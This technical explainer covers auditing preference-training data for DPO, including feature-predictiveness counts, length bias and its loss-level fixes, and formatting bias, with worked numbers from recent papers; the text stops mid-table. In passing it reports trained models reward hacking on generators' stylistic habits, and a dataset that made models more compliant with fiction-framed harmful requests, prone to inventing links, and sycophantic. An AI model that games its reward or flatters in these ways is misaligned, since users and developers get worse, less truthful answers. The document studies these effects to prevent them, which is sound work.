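Before training on a set of preference pairs, a developer can check which surface features predict the labels. Most of the work is counting, which takes minutes. A training run takes far longer, and the resulting benchmark scores don't show which feature of the pairs caused a change. The main thing to measure is how often someone could correctly guess the chosen response from a single feature, such as whether each response contains a bulleted list.

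### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, call this number $\text{Acc}_f$. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The guesser bets on the response with the feature and tosses a coin when both responses have it or neither does:

$$\text{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_w) > f(y_l)\big) + \tfrac12\, P\big(f(y_w) = f(y_l)\big)$$

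At 0.5, the feature gives no information about the label. Below 0.5, it marks the rejected response, so the guesser would do better to pick the other response.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs. In 300 of them only the chosen response has a list, in 120 only the rejected one does, in 200 both do, and in 380 neither does. The guesser is right in the first 300 pairs, wrong in the next 120, and right in half of the other 580, so $\text{Acc}_f$ is (300 + 290) / 1,000, or 0.59.

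The same number follows from two rates. Lists appear in 500 of the chosen responses and 320 of the rejected ones, so $p_c$ = 0.50 and $p_r$ = 0.32. Pairs in which both responses have a list add equally to both rates and cancel out of the difference, which leaves

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_c - p_r) = 0.59$$

Curci and colleagues prove this formula for pairs in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. They use the absolute value $|p_c - p_r|$, so the result is never below 0.5. Their proof treats the two responses as independent draws, but the counting argument doesn't need that assumption, so the formula also holds for the best and worst samples of a single model.

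The difference also matters for training, because the first DPO update on the simplified policy changes each feature's weight in proportion to the feature's average gap between chosen and rejected responses. For a yes-or-no feature, that gap is exactly $p_c - p_r$. For a count, such as the number of words, $\text{Acc}_f$ measures how often the longer response is chosen but not how much longer it is, so a developer should also record the average difference.

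$\text{Acc}_f$ can make a rare feature look harmless. Suppose again that 2% of samples are refusals and that the scorer always ranks them last. In best-versus-worst pairs from pools of five, refusals make up 9.6% of the rejected responses and practically none of the chosen ones, so $\text{Acc}_f$ is only 0.55 when predicting that refusals lose. But in the pairs where just one response is a refusal, the refusal always loses. It helps to also report accuracy among only the pairs whose responses differ in the feature, which in the example with lists is 300 out of 420, or 71%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports this for 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of training data for reward models. When only one response used list-style formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

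Two strong biases in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total. In this example, half of the prompts are math problems and half ask for a story.

| Prompts | Pairs | Chosen responses with a list | Rejected responses with a list | $\text{Acc}_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 500 | 350 | 150 | 0.70 |
| Stories | 500 | 100 | 300 | 0.30 |
| All | 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 0.50 |

Responses with lists tend to be chosen for math prompts and rejected for story prompts, so lists seem to make no difference over the whole dataset. Someone who used this pattern to guess which response was chosen would be right 70% of the time. The policy is also given the prompt, so it can learn to use lists in math and avoid them in stories.

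### A procedure to run before training

1. List the surface features that a short script can detect: words, bullet points, numbered lists, headings, bold text, code blocks, math markup, links, emojis, apologies, refusals, disclaimers, questions to the user and the language of the response. Add at least one intended feature, such as a correct final answer, for comparison.

2. For each feature, compute $\text{Acc}_f$, the accuracy among pairs that differ, and the average difference. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of $\text{Acc}_f$ is at most 1.6 percentage points. Some of several dozen features will seem predictive by chance, so split the data in half and check that both halves agree on the direction. Goodfire, an interpretability company, includes this check in its online explorer for preference data.

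3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the differences in all the surface features at once, and test it on prompts it was not fitted to. Weak clues add up. Five independent clues that are each right 60% of the time are right 68% of the time by majority vote. The result is a rough measure of how much of the labeling a policy could reproduce without judging content.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each kind of prompt. With only 200 pairs the standard error rises to as much as 3.5 points, so very fine categories are of little use.

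5. Read at least 60 rejected responses for each kind of prompt. If 5% of them share a defect, 60 will include at least one example 95% of the time. Then read the pairs on which the regression was most confident, because those are the ones that surface features separate best.

No study has established what accuracy is too high, but a feature's accuracy can be compared with that of the intended feature from step 1. If the longer response is chosen in 76% of pairs and the correct one in only 60%, length is easier to learn from these pairs than correctness.

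### When two fixed models write the pairs

Curci and colleagues measured such biases in data built by the delta-learning recipe, which labels the larger model's response as chosen without using a judge model. They started from the preference data for OLMo2-1B, a small open model. That data contained responses from many models, ranked by a judge model. They made five new versions by keeping the prompts and replacing all the responses, using two models from one family for each version. They then trained OLMo2-1B on each version, starting from the checkpoint before preference training.

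| Chosen / rejected | Chosen response longer | Median difference (characters) | Change in benchmark average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, many models and a judge | 55.25% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-0.6B | 81.66% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B | 81.49% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma2-27B / Gemma2-9B | 86.96% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo2-7B / OLMo2-1B | 47.72% | 0 | −0.88 |
| OLMo2-32B / OLMo2-1B | 43.84% | −8 | −0.44 |

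The five single-pair datasets lowered the average score over four benchmarks by 0.14 points, while the original data raised it by 4.80. Four other models trained on all five versions also gained less from single-pair data (0.14 to 0.82 points on average) than from the original (0.52 to 3.83).

Length alone can't explain the poor results, because the OLMo2 pairs had almost no length difference and did no better than the others. The training loss also divided each log-probability by the length of the response, which weakens length bias. The researchers therefore recorded 11 formatting features in answers to grade-school math problems, such as bold text, bullet points and the marker before the final answer, and fitted a logistic regression on them to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked chosen response gets a higher score than a randomly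 picked rejected one, was 83% for one of the OLMo2 pairs and 100% for another pair of models. In the second case, formatting alone was enough to identify which model wrote a response, and therefore its label.

Some of those markers might be part of the answer format the task requires. Curci and colleagues reply that a required marker would appear in both responses and so would not separate them. This is true only if both models follow the format. If the smaller model often doesn't, the marker is partly a sign of following instructions.

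The trained policies' implicit rewards ranked the chosen response above the rejected one about 27 percentage points more often on the single-pair data than on the original data, with little or no benefit on benchmarks. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking that exploits the generators' habits. However, judged data from many models contain more close calls and labeling errors, so we would expect them to be harder to order even without reward hacking.

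Nobody has shown directly that the style differences caused the poor results. That would require removing them and training again, which the researchers considered impractical because the relevant features vary across domains. Instead, they tested the idea indirectly by using more models to generate the responses. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and drew the chosen response for each prompt from a higher tier than the rejected one, again without a judge. When several models write the chosen responses, the style of any one model should predict the label less well. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B, but fell from 0.14 to 0.06 for Mistral-7B. All four gains were still well below those from the original data.

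This modestly supports the explanation. Using nine models also changed how good the responses were and how they differed, and the improvement came mostly from IFEval, a benchmark of following exact instructions. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.11 points on IFEval and lost about 0.9 on average over the other six benchmarks. The finding also conflicts with Geng and colleagues' result that data from a single pair of Qwen models worked as well as judged data from many models.

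### What carries over to one model's best and worst samples

When the policy writes both responses, authorship can't distinguish them. At any pool size, the rates $p_c$ and $p_r$ differ only for features that correlate with the scorer's ratings, so an AUROC of 100% from style alone would be very surprising. But a scorer's preferences are as consistent as a model's style, and collecting more pairs won't average them out. In the earlier length example, the longer response was chosen in 76% of pairs from pools of five, close to the 82% for Qwen3-4B against Qwen3-0.6B.

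For these pairs, $\text{Acc}_f$ also depends on the size of the pool, so it needs a baseline. To get one, the developer can draw two random responses from each pool, label them with the same scorer and compute $\text{Acc}_f$ again.

| Feature | Random pairs | Best and worst of 5 | Best and worst of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, correlated 0.4 with the score | 63% | 76% | 95% |
| Refusal, 2% of samples and always ranked last | 52% | 55% | 99% |

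If a feature already predicts the label in random pairs, it reflects the scorer's general preferences, and choosing different pairs won't remove it. One that predicts the label about 50% of the time in random pairs but far more often in best-versus-worst pairs comes from a few unusual responses. The developer can filter out those responses or use a smaller pool.

The closest equivalent here to adding generators would be to use several scorers, since the scorer creates the gap. Curci and colleagues prove that a pool of generators removes the bias only if the surface feature is unrelated to quality across the pool. If stronger models generally write longer answers, a larger pool leaves the length bias in place. By analogy, several scorers that all overrate headings would still produce pairs that favor headings.

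### Finding features that nobody listed

Developers can only count the features they think of. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding others. The method converts both responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active components, then learns 32 components, each representing a recurring kind of difference, with about four active in any pair. A language model describes what distinguishes the responses in pairs where a component is strongly active, and a second model checks the description on 300 other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

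The first two steps don't use the labels, so a developer can see how the responses in a dataset differ before paying anyone to compare them. Those differences depend heavily on how the responses were sampled. Annotators received the same instructions for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content.

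The features predicted the labels with an average AUROC of 0.672 across five of the seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. They captured 93% of the reward model's advantage over chance on LMArena, a site where the public votes on chatbot answers, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic. Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing. They mentioned at least one of the features active in the pair in 60.4% of these explanations, compared with 33.3% for randomly picked inactive features.

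On LMArena, refusing a request had the strongest effect, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were for toxic or sexual content. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and other scores hardly changed.

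PRISM is the closest of the seven datasets to best-versus-worst data. Its annotators ranked four responses, and Movva and colleagues used only the top and bottom ones to predict labels. The largest effect, at 44 points, was for giving an informative answer of several sentences instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgment. This difference appeared in 23% of pairs, and those pairs contain little information about what makes one full answer better than another.

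Preferences also differed between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen in the Reddit and LMArena data, but less likely in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixed these datasets and checked only the combined results might find no preference about jokes, just as lists seemed not to matter in the example with math and stories.

A major limitation of the method is that text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Movva and colleagues therefore removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. A developer has to check correctness separately for those prompts.

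### Examining the pairs with the model to be trained

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of the model they were about to train, rather than on separate embeddings. They ran the chosen and rejected responses through the model and tested which concepts were more active in one group than the other. Most of the work used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 response pairs used to train the OLMo models. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary by the same team, reports that these differences predicted changes in the model's behavior with an R² of 0.9, accounting for 90% of the variation.

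The predictions included several changes that a developer could easily miss. Training on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests framed as fiction. It also made them add more links to answers on sensitive topics, and almost all the links were invented. Flattery did not increase on a general test, but the trained model flattered people who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. As with lists in math and stories, the effect appeared only in one kind of prompt.

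To check the method, the team rewrote responses for 5% of the prompts so that the chosen ones mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated prompts, and the method identified the cause. Any developer can test an audit by planting a known fault in this way. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, added a footnote mark to 55% of the winning jokes in one dataset and 15% of the losing ones, which corresponds to an $\text{Acc}_f$ of 0.70. Their checks caught all such planted marks. An audit that misses a mark this common will probably miss real biases of the same size.

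*Where do LLM values come from* reports weaker results from a separate attempt at prediction. It used the average difference between chosen and rejected responses to forecast how training would reorder 265 values that a model expresses, such as respect for intellectual property. The forecasts were better than chance, but much of their success may have come from predicting whether the model would refuse more or less often. Using 1% of the data gave nearly the same forecasts as using all of it, so an audit of this kind need not process every pair.

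### When a predictive feature is part of quality

An audit shows which features correlate with being chosen or rejected, but a correlated feature may be a good reason for the choice. For example, an answer to a two-part question may be longer because it answers both parts. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the request, as when someone asked for elegant outfits and got advice on renting clothes. The annotators were probably right each time, but a model trained on their choices could learn to avoid the subject even where it is relevant.

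One check is to compare only pairs whose responses match on the suspect feature, such as length. If the scorer still rates correct answers higher among responses of similar length, it is rewarding more than length. But as Spangher and colleagues point out, holding a feature constant changes what the data measure. Matching on length shows which of two equally long answers is better, and doesn't show whether extra length is worthwhile.

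Rewriting responses gives stronger evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They paired the two rewrites so that both responses carried the marks of rewriting, and showed the pairs to people and to four reward models trained on Skywork data. The reward models mostly agreed with people about list formatting, which predicted the label fairly well in that data, but disagreed with the human majority more than half the time about jargon, which barely predicted it. Ranking features by $\text{Acc}_f$ alone would therefore have led a developer to worry about list formatting instead of jargon.

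No list of features accounts for everything the labels reflect. Spangher and colleagues tried to predict upvotes on short stories from written criteria, and reached an AUROC of 0.665 with 144 of them. A model trained on the stories themselves reached 0.79, or about 0.74 after the researchers corrected for 70 features they judged spurious. The remaining gap could reflect real quality that is hard to describe, or biases that nobody has named.

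A high $\text{Acc}_f$ also does not prove that training will teach the feature. In the math experiment by Lee and colleagues, scores rose slightly whether the correct answer was always chosen or always rejected.

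## Length

Preference training often makes a model's answers longer, and it can do so in three ways. The scorer may give longer responses higher scores. Selecting pairs by score then makes the chosen responses longer, on average, than the rejected ones. The DPO loss also sums log-probabilities over all tokens, so the size of a response's implicit reward depends partly on its length. Fixing one of these causes usually leaves the others in place, which helps explain why well-known fixes have had mixed results.

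### Scorers that prefer long responses

The first detailed evidence came from reinforcement learning. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgments of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated labels). They sorted responses by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band, where length couldn't explain the increase.

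| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before / after PPO | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Labeled pairs won by the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

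On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer responses. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses only for approaching a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as models trained with the real reward model did. Simulated annotators judged these comparisons, and they may have preferred longer answers too.

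The last two rows of the table matter most for choosing a scorer. People preferred the longer WebGPT answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the scores of the reward model trained on their preferences correlated with length at 0.72 among eight responses to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues traced this amplification to how the reward model learned. It scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally, and when it became confident, it mostly favored the longer answer, including in many pairs that it got wrong.

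Choosing the best and worst responses from a pool enlarges the length preference again. If scores and lengths are roughly normal, a scorer whose scores have a correlation of 0.72 with length rates the longer response higher in 76% of random pairs, and the chosen response is longer in about 93% of best-versus-worst pairs from pools of five. A preference for length that accounted for 56% of the human verdicts would then predict nearly every label.

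Labels from a judge model can also make a trained model's answers longer. Geng and colleagues trained one model on pairs labeled by the size of the model that wrote each response, and another on the same responses after GPT-4o relabeled them. The second model's answers were about 200 characters longer on average. Only the labels differed, so the judge's choices must have caused the extra length.

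### How the loss counts tokens

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward is too. Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the policy has raised the log-probability of each token by an average of 0.02 in the chosen responses and 0.01 in the rejected ones.

If both responses have 200 tokens, the sums are 4 and 2, and the implicit margin is 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, the sums are 8 and 2, and the margin is 0.6. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 400, both sums are 4, and the margin is zero. The advantage per token is the same in all three pairs, but the loss treats the second pair as learned well and the third as not learned at all.

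Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, describe the second pair's reward as overestimated and the third's as underestimated. They argue that overestimated pairs contribute more to the gradient and so make the model verbose. The example supports only part of this. A 400-token response contributes twice as many token terms to the gradient as a 200-token one, but the pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.35 as its margin grows from zero to 0.6, which reduces the longer chosen response's contribution.

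Summing over tokens doesn't always favor long responses, because the direction of the distortion also depends on whether probabilities are rising or falling. DPO often makes both responses less likely. If the changes per token are −0.01 for the chosen response and −0.02 for the rejected one, the margins swap, becoming zero for the pair with the longer chosen response and 0.6 for the pair with the longer rejected response.

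*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) offers a different argument, based on the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability. The slope is steeper for the less probable response, which is usually the longer one, but this difference disappears from the actual update because the gradient of a log-probability already divides by the probability. The paper's other observation is more convincing. Training makes long text more likely when the longer response is chosen, but when the longer response is rejected, the probability it loses need not go to short answers.

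### From a four-token difference to doubled length

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of the problem in DPO. It trained Pythia on two sets of human preferences. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens in the dialogue data and 37.9 in the summarization data, compared with 75.7 and 35.2 for the rejected ones. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still. People had labeled both datasets, so best-versus-worst selection did not cause the increase.

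A toy policy shows how a difference of four tokens could lead to this. Suppose the policy stops after each token with a probability of 0.5%, so that its responses average 200 tokens. Halving that probability doubles the average length to 400 but raises the log-probability of continuing by only 0.0025 per token. For a pair whose chosen response is 200 tokens longer, the margin rises by just 0.05 at β = 0.1, and the pair's weight drops from 0.50 to 0.49. Training therefore pushes toward longer responses almost as hard as before. A real model's chance of stopping depends on what it has written so far, but the arithmetic suggests that DPO has no natural point at which this push ends.

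Park and colleagues also found little or no correlation between length and implicit reward on the responses in the dataset, but on the trained policy's own responses, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward. A developer who looks for length bias only in the dataset's pairs could therefore miss it.

Their remedy, often called R-DPO, starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts a penalty of α for each token from the reward. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before, and the loss gains one term:

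$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and one whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter starts at 0.73. The model therefore learns less from pairs where length could explain the preference and more from pairs where the shorter response won.

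The penalized models stayed much closer to their original length. Some of them matched the length of ordinary DPO models trained with a large β, but had win rates up to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries, as judged by GPT-4. On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch and reached its best win rate there. The penalized model kept improving for two epochs and ended with a higher win rate, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the divergence from the reference policy. We would expect this if learning an easy feature such as length had been keeping the model from learning harder ones.

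### Changing how the loss counts

Three other corrections change the sum over tokens. Length-normalized DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so the margin is the difference between per-token averages. Lu and colleagues describe a version that also multiplies by the mean length of the two responses, to keep margins on their usual scale.

SamPO, the method they prefer, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains and ignores the rest. LD-DPO, the method from *Length Desensitization*, keeps every token but multiplies the log-probabilities of those beyond the shorter response's length by a number α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 it is ordinary DPO, and at α = 0 it cuts the longer response off where the shorter one ends.

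The table applies each method to the earlier example. The SamPO figures are averages over its random draws.

| Chosen / rejected tokens | DPO | Length-normalized | SamPO | LD-DPO (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 400 / 200 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 200 / 400 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each method has a weakness. Averaging dilutes the tokens that decide quality, so a wrong final number counts half as much in a 400-token response as in a 200-token one. If those two responses were paired, SamPO would leave out the longer one's final number half the time. On average, SamPO's margin is the length-normalized margin multiplied by the shorter length, so it amounts to a noisy form of normalization, although Lu and colleagues value the variation between tokens that averaging removes. SamPO also gives a pair of 1,000-token responses five times the margin of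 a pair of 200-token responses with the same difference per token. LD-DPO discounts by position, so it can discount the conclusion of a long response. It also leaves the opening untouched, even though a sentence such as "Here are ten ways to do this" already commits the model to a long answer.

All three corrections leave the labels unchanged. If the chosen response is longer in 76% of pairs, training with a corrected loss still makes the contents of long responses more likely. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO, with less verbosity. In tests on Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, LD-DPO produced answers 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's. More capable models had a weaker tendency to lengthen their answers.

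### A comparison from 2026

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) compared several corrections on MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 annotators judged each pair of responses. The longer response won about 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other.

Bias-adjusted DPO adds a term in the same place as R-DPO's length penalty. It adds a number to the margin when the chosen response is longer and subtracts it when the rejected response is longer, whereas R-DPO applies a fixed penalty per token. Training fits this number together with the policy, so that the number can account for the annotators' shared preference for length before the policy learns it.

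The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B three times with each method. The accuracy gap in the table shows how much better the policy's implicit reward predicted held-out labels when the responses differed in length than when they didn't. A large positive gap suggests that the policy relies on length.

| Method | Tokens (0.5B) | Accuracy gap (0.5B) | Tokens (8B) | Accuracy gap (8B) |
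|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| Bias-adjusted DPO | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO (α = 0.005) | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's for the smaller model and about the same length for the larger one. The accuracy gap narrowed somewhat, which is consistent with SamPO correcting the sum over tokens but not the labels. The SamPO policies also moved further from the reference policy than the DPO policies, which may account for some of the extra length.

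R-DPO controlled length best, though Ferrara and colleagues regard its negative gap as a sign that it overcorrected. It is also hard to tune. At a published setting of α = 0.02, answers shrank to 138 tokens and used more markdown than DPO's. The formula suggests that, at this setting, the model learns almost entirely from pairs in which the shorter response won. If the chosen response is 200 tokens longer, the penalty adds 4 to the margin and the pair starts with a weight of 0.02, while a pair with the lengths reversed starts at 0.98. Because α applies to each token of length difference, a value that suits 40-token summaries can be far too large for 400-token answers.

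Length bias may be harder to correct when training is repeated over several rounds. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested R-DPO and a length penalty on the scores in iterative DPO, where each round trains on new responses from the latest policy. Both shortened answers only to a limited degree. A biased scorer can favor long responses in every round, so a correction to the loss has to counter the same bias each time.

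Ferrara and colleagues used human verdicts, which are noisier than a scorer's ranking. In best-versus-worst pairs, the longer response may be the preferred one far more than 73% of the time, so the methods in their table may rank differently on such pairs.

### Choosing pairs with length in mind

Developers can deal with length when they build the pairs, before training starts. The simplest rules discard pairs whose responses differ too much in length. The LLM-jp-4 recipe, for example, limits the ratio of lengths to 1.5. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two kinds of pairs that the Allen Institute for AI built for its instruction-following models. For some, a judge rated responses from several models, and the lowest-rated became the rejected response. Others paired a response from a large model with one from a small model. Both kinds favored longer responses. Before filtering, the chosen response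 was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the others. The team limited the difference, rather than the ratio, to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data.

A limit on the difference in length removes different pairs than a limit on the ratio. Responses of 60 and 150 tokens pass a 100-token difference limit but fail a ratio limit of 1.5, while responses of 1,000 and 1,400 tokens fail the first and pass the second. The ratio limit is stricter for short responses and looser for long ones.

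The Olmo team built datasets with different length limits and compared the resulting models. Length control made answers much shorter and lowered scores on some benchmarks, particularly the math tests AIME and MATH, but in informal trials the team almost always preferred the shorter model. After the next stage, reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model performed better, and its training was also steadier. The team suspects that a model that uses fewer tokens makes better use of the fixed 8,000-token window allowed at that stage. This matters to developers who plan further training, because a benchmark run straight after DPO would have favored the model that later performed worse.

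Limiting the length difference within each pair doesn't stop the longer response from winning more often. If it wins three-quarters of the pairs that remain, length still predicts the label. Even small differences can cause problems. Park and colleagues found this with a difference of four tokens, and the model that learned from one extra heading went on to turn nearly every word into a heading.

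Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by grouping pairs by length difference and discarding some until the longer and shorter responses won equally often in each group. This worked well on Stack, where a model trained with the new reward model averaged 148 tokens, down from 257, and beat the standard version 57% of the time. On WebGPT, though, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, and on RLCD its correlation with length was still 0.62. Balancing can also discard much of the data. If the chosen response is longer in 76% of pairs, a developer keeps at most 48% of the data, and if it is longer in 93%, at most 14%.

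*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta and two universities, extended the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues. It changes which responses enter the pair, so it doesn't have to discard prompts. It pairs the shortest response whose score is close to the highest with the longest response whose score is close to the lowest. A parameter ρ defines "close" as a share of the distance between the highest and lowest scores.

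Suppose five responses score 4.6, 4.5, 3.8, 3.1 and 3.0. The first two are 320 and 190 words long, and the last two are 260 and 120. Ordinary selection pairs the first with the last, so the chosen response is 200 words longer. With ρ = 0.1, scores of at least 4.44 count as near the top and scores of at most 3.16 as near the bottom. The rule pairs the 190-word response, as chosen, with the 260-word one, as rejected, so the chosen response is 70 words shorter. The score gap shrinks only from 1.6 to 1.4. In general, the rule keeps at least 1 − 2ρ of the original gap.

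The project compared this with best-versus-worst selection. It took a Llama-3-8B model after three rounds of self-rewarding training and ran the fourth round in four ways, with seven responses per prompt.

| Rule for the fourth round | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best versus worst (ρ = 0) | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
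| ρ = 0.3 | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |
| Filter at 2,500 characters | 32.9% | 33.3% | 1,982 |

Answers were 12% shorter at ρ = 0.3 than under ordinary selection, which is a clear effect. The differences in length-controlled win rate between the first three rows are too small to interpret, since each row is a single run. The plain filter did worst on that measure, by about two to three points, which is only weak evidence against filters. All four runs started from a model that had been through three rounds of length control, so the table understates the effect ordinary selection would have over four rounds.

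The best value of ρ depends on the scorer. When the project also trained the policy to be a better judge, ordinary selection gave answers of 2,212 characters in the fourth round. Keeping them at about 2,000 required ρ = 0.4. At that setting, the rule guarantees only a fifth of the original score gap, so more of the labels may be wrong.

Developers can also change what the pairs teach by correcting the scores before selecting any responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that a correction can remove the correlation between reward and length across a whole dataset without removing it among the responses to a single prompt, and only the second correlation affects which response in a pool scores highest. The simplest way to correct for length within prompts is to subtract each prompt's average from its scores and lengths, fit one slope across all prompts, and deduct the predicted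 effect of length from every score. For the earlier scorer, whose ratings correlate 0.6 with quality and 0.4 with length when quality and length are unrelated, this reduces the correlation with length to zero and raises the correlation with quality to 0.65.

### When longer answers are better

All of these remedies risk removing useful content, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from usefulness by dividing a response's quality, as a judge sees it, into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they estimate from its conditional entropy.

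One test used three copies of a GPT-4 answer pasted together. This tripled the length without adding information, and the result lost to the original more often than it won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. When GPT-4 was asked for concise, ordinary or detailed answers, the detailed ones won most often and the concise ones least. The judge evidently wasn't choosing by length alone, and Singhal and colleagues' results suggest the same. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples gave answers of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the model trained only on length won 56% of the time with 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that this model had learned to be more descriptive.

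Length is often a proxy for information, but more information isn't always better for the person asking. In an example from Hu and colleagues, someone asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred the long discussion, while people preferred the short reply. The difference can be more serious in medicine, where *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety.

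Hu and colleagues also measured how much of DPO's benefit remains when length is held equal. They compared Tülu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters before and after DPO, each time against reference answers of similar length. DPO still helped, but by less than the standard comparison suggested, because some of the improvement measured there had come from length.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference labels alone can't show whether longer answers are better or every annotator shares a bias toward them. Their method keeps the reference policy's length tendencies by default, so a developer who wants something else has to choose a target. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests have no correct length until the user states one.

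Correcting for length when the scorer has no bias toward it seems to do only modest harm, at least in a simple case. Suppose a scorer gives no credit for length itself, but length and quality have a correlation of 0.3. Deducting the effect of length would lower the scorer's correlation with quality from 0.60 to 0.56, a slightly smaller change than the gain from 0.60 to 0.65 when the preference for length was pure bias. The correction does more harm where length and quality are closely linked, as in long chains of reasoning. For its instruction-following models, the Olmo team applied the 100-token limit only to chat and multi-turn data, where people had to read the result, and not to the math and code pairs.

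## Formatting and style

Every response has a length, so developers can correct a scorer for length with a single slope. Bold text, lists, links, emojis and tone are harder to correct for because there are many such features, most appear in only some responses, and different scorers reward different features.

### How scorers come to reward formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested seven scorers on pairs of responses that differed in only one feature, with 200 pairs per feature. For example, they collected responses that contained a list, made a second version of each without the list, and had each scorer pick the better version. A scorer that ignores formatting should pick each version about half the time. The table shows how often five of the scorers picked the version with the feature.

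| Scorer | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
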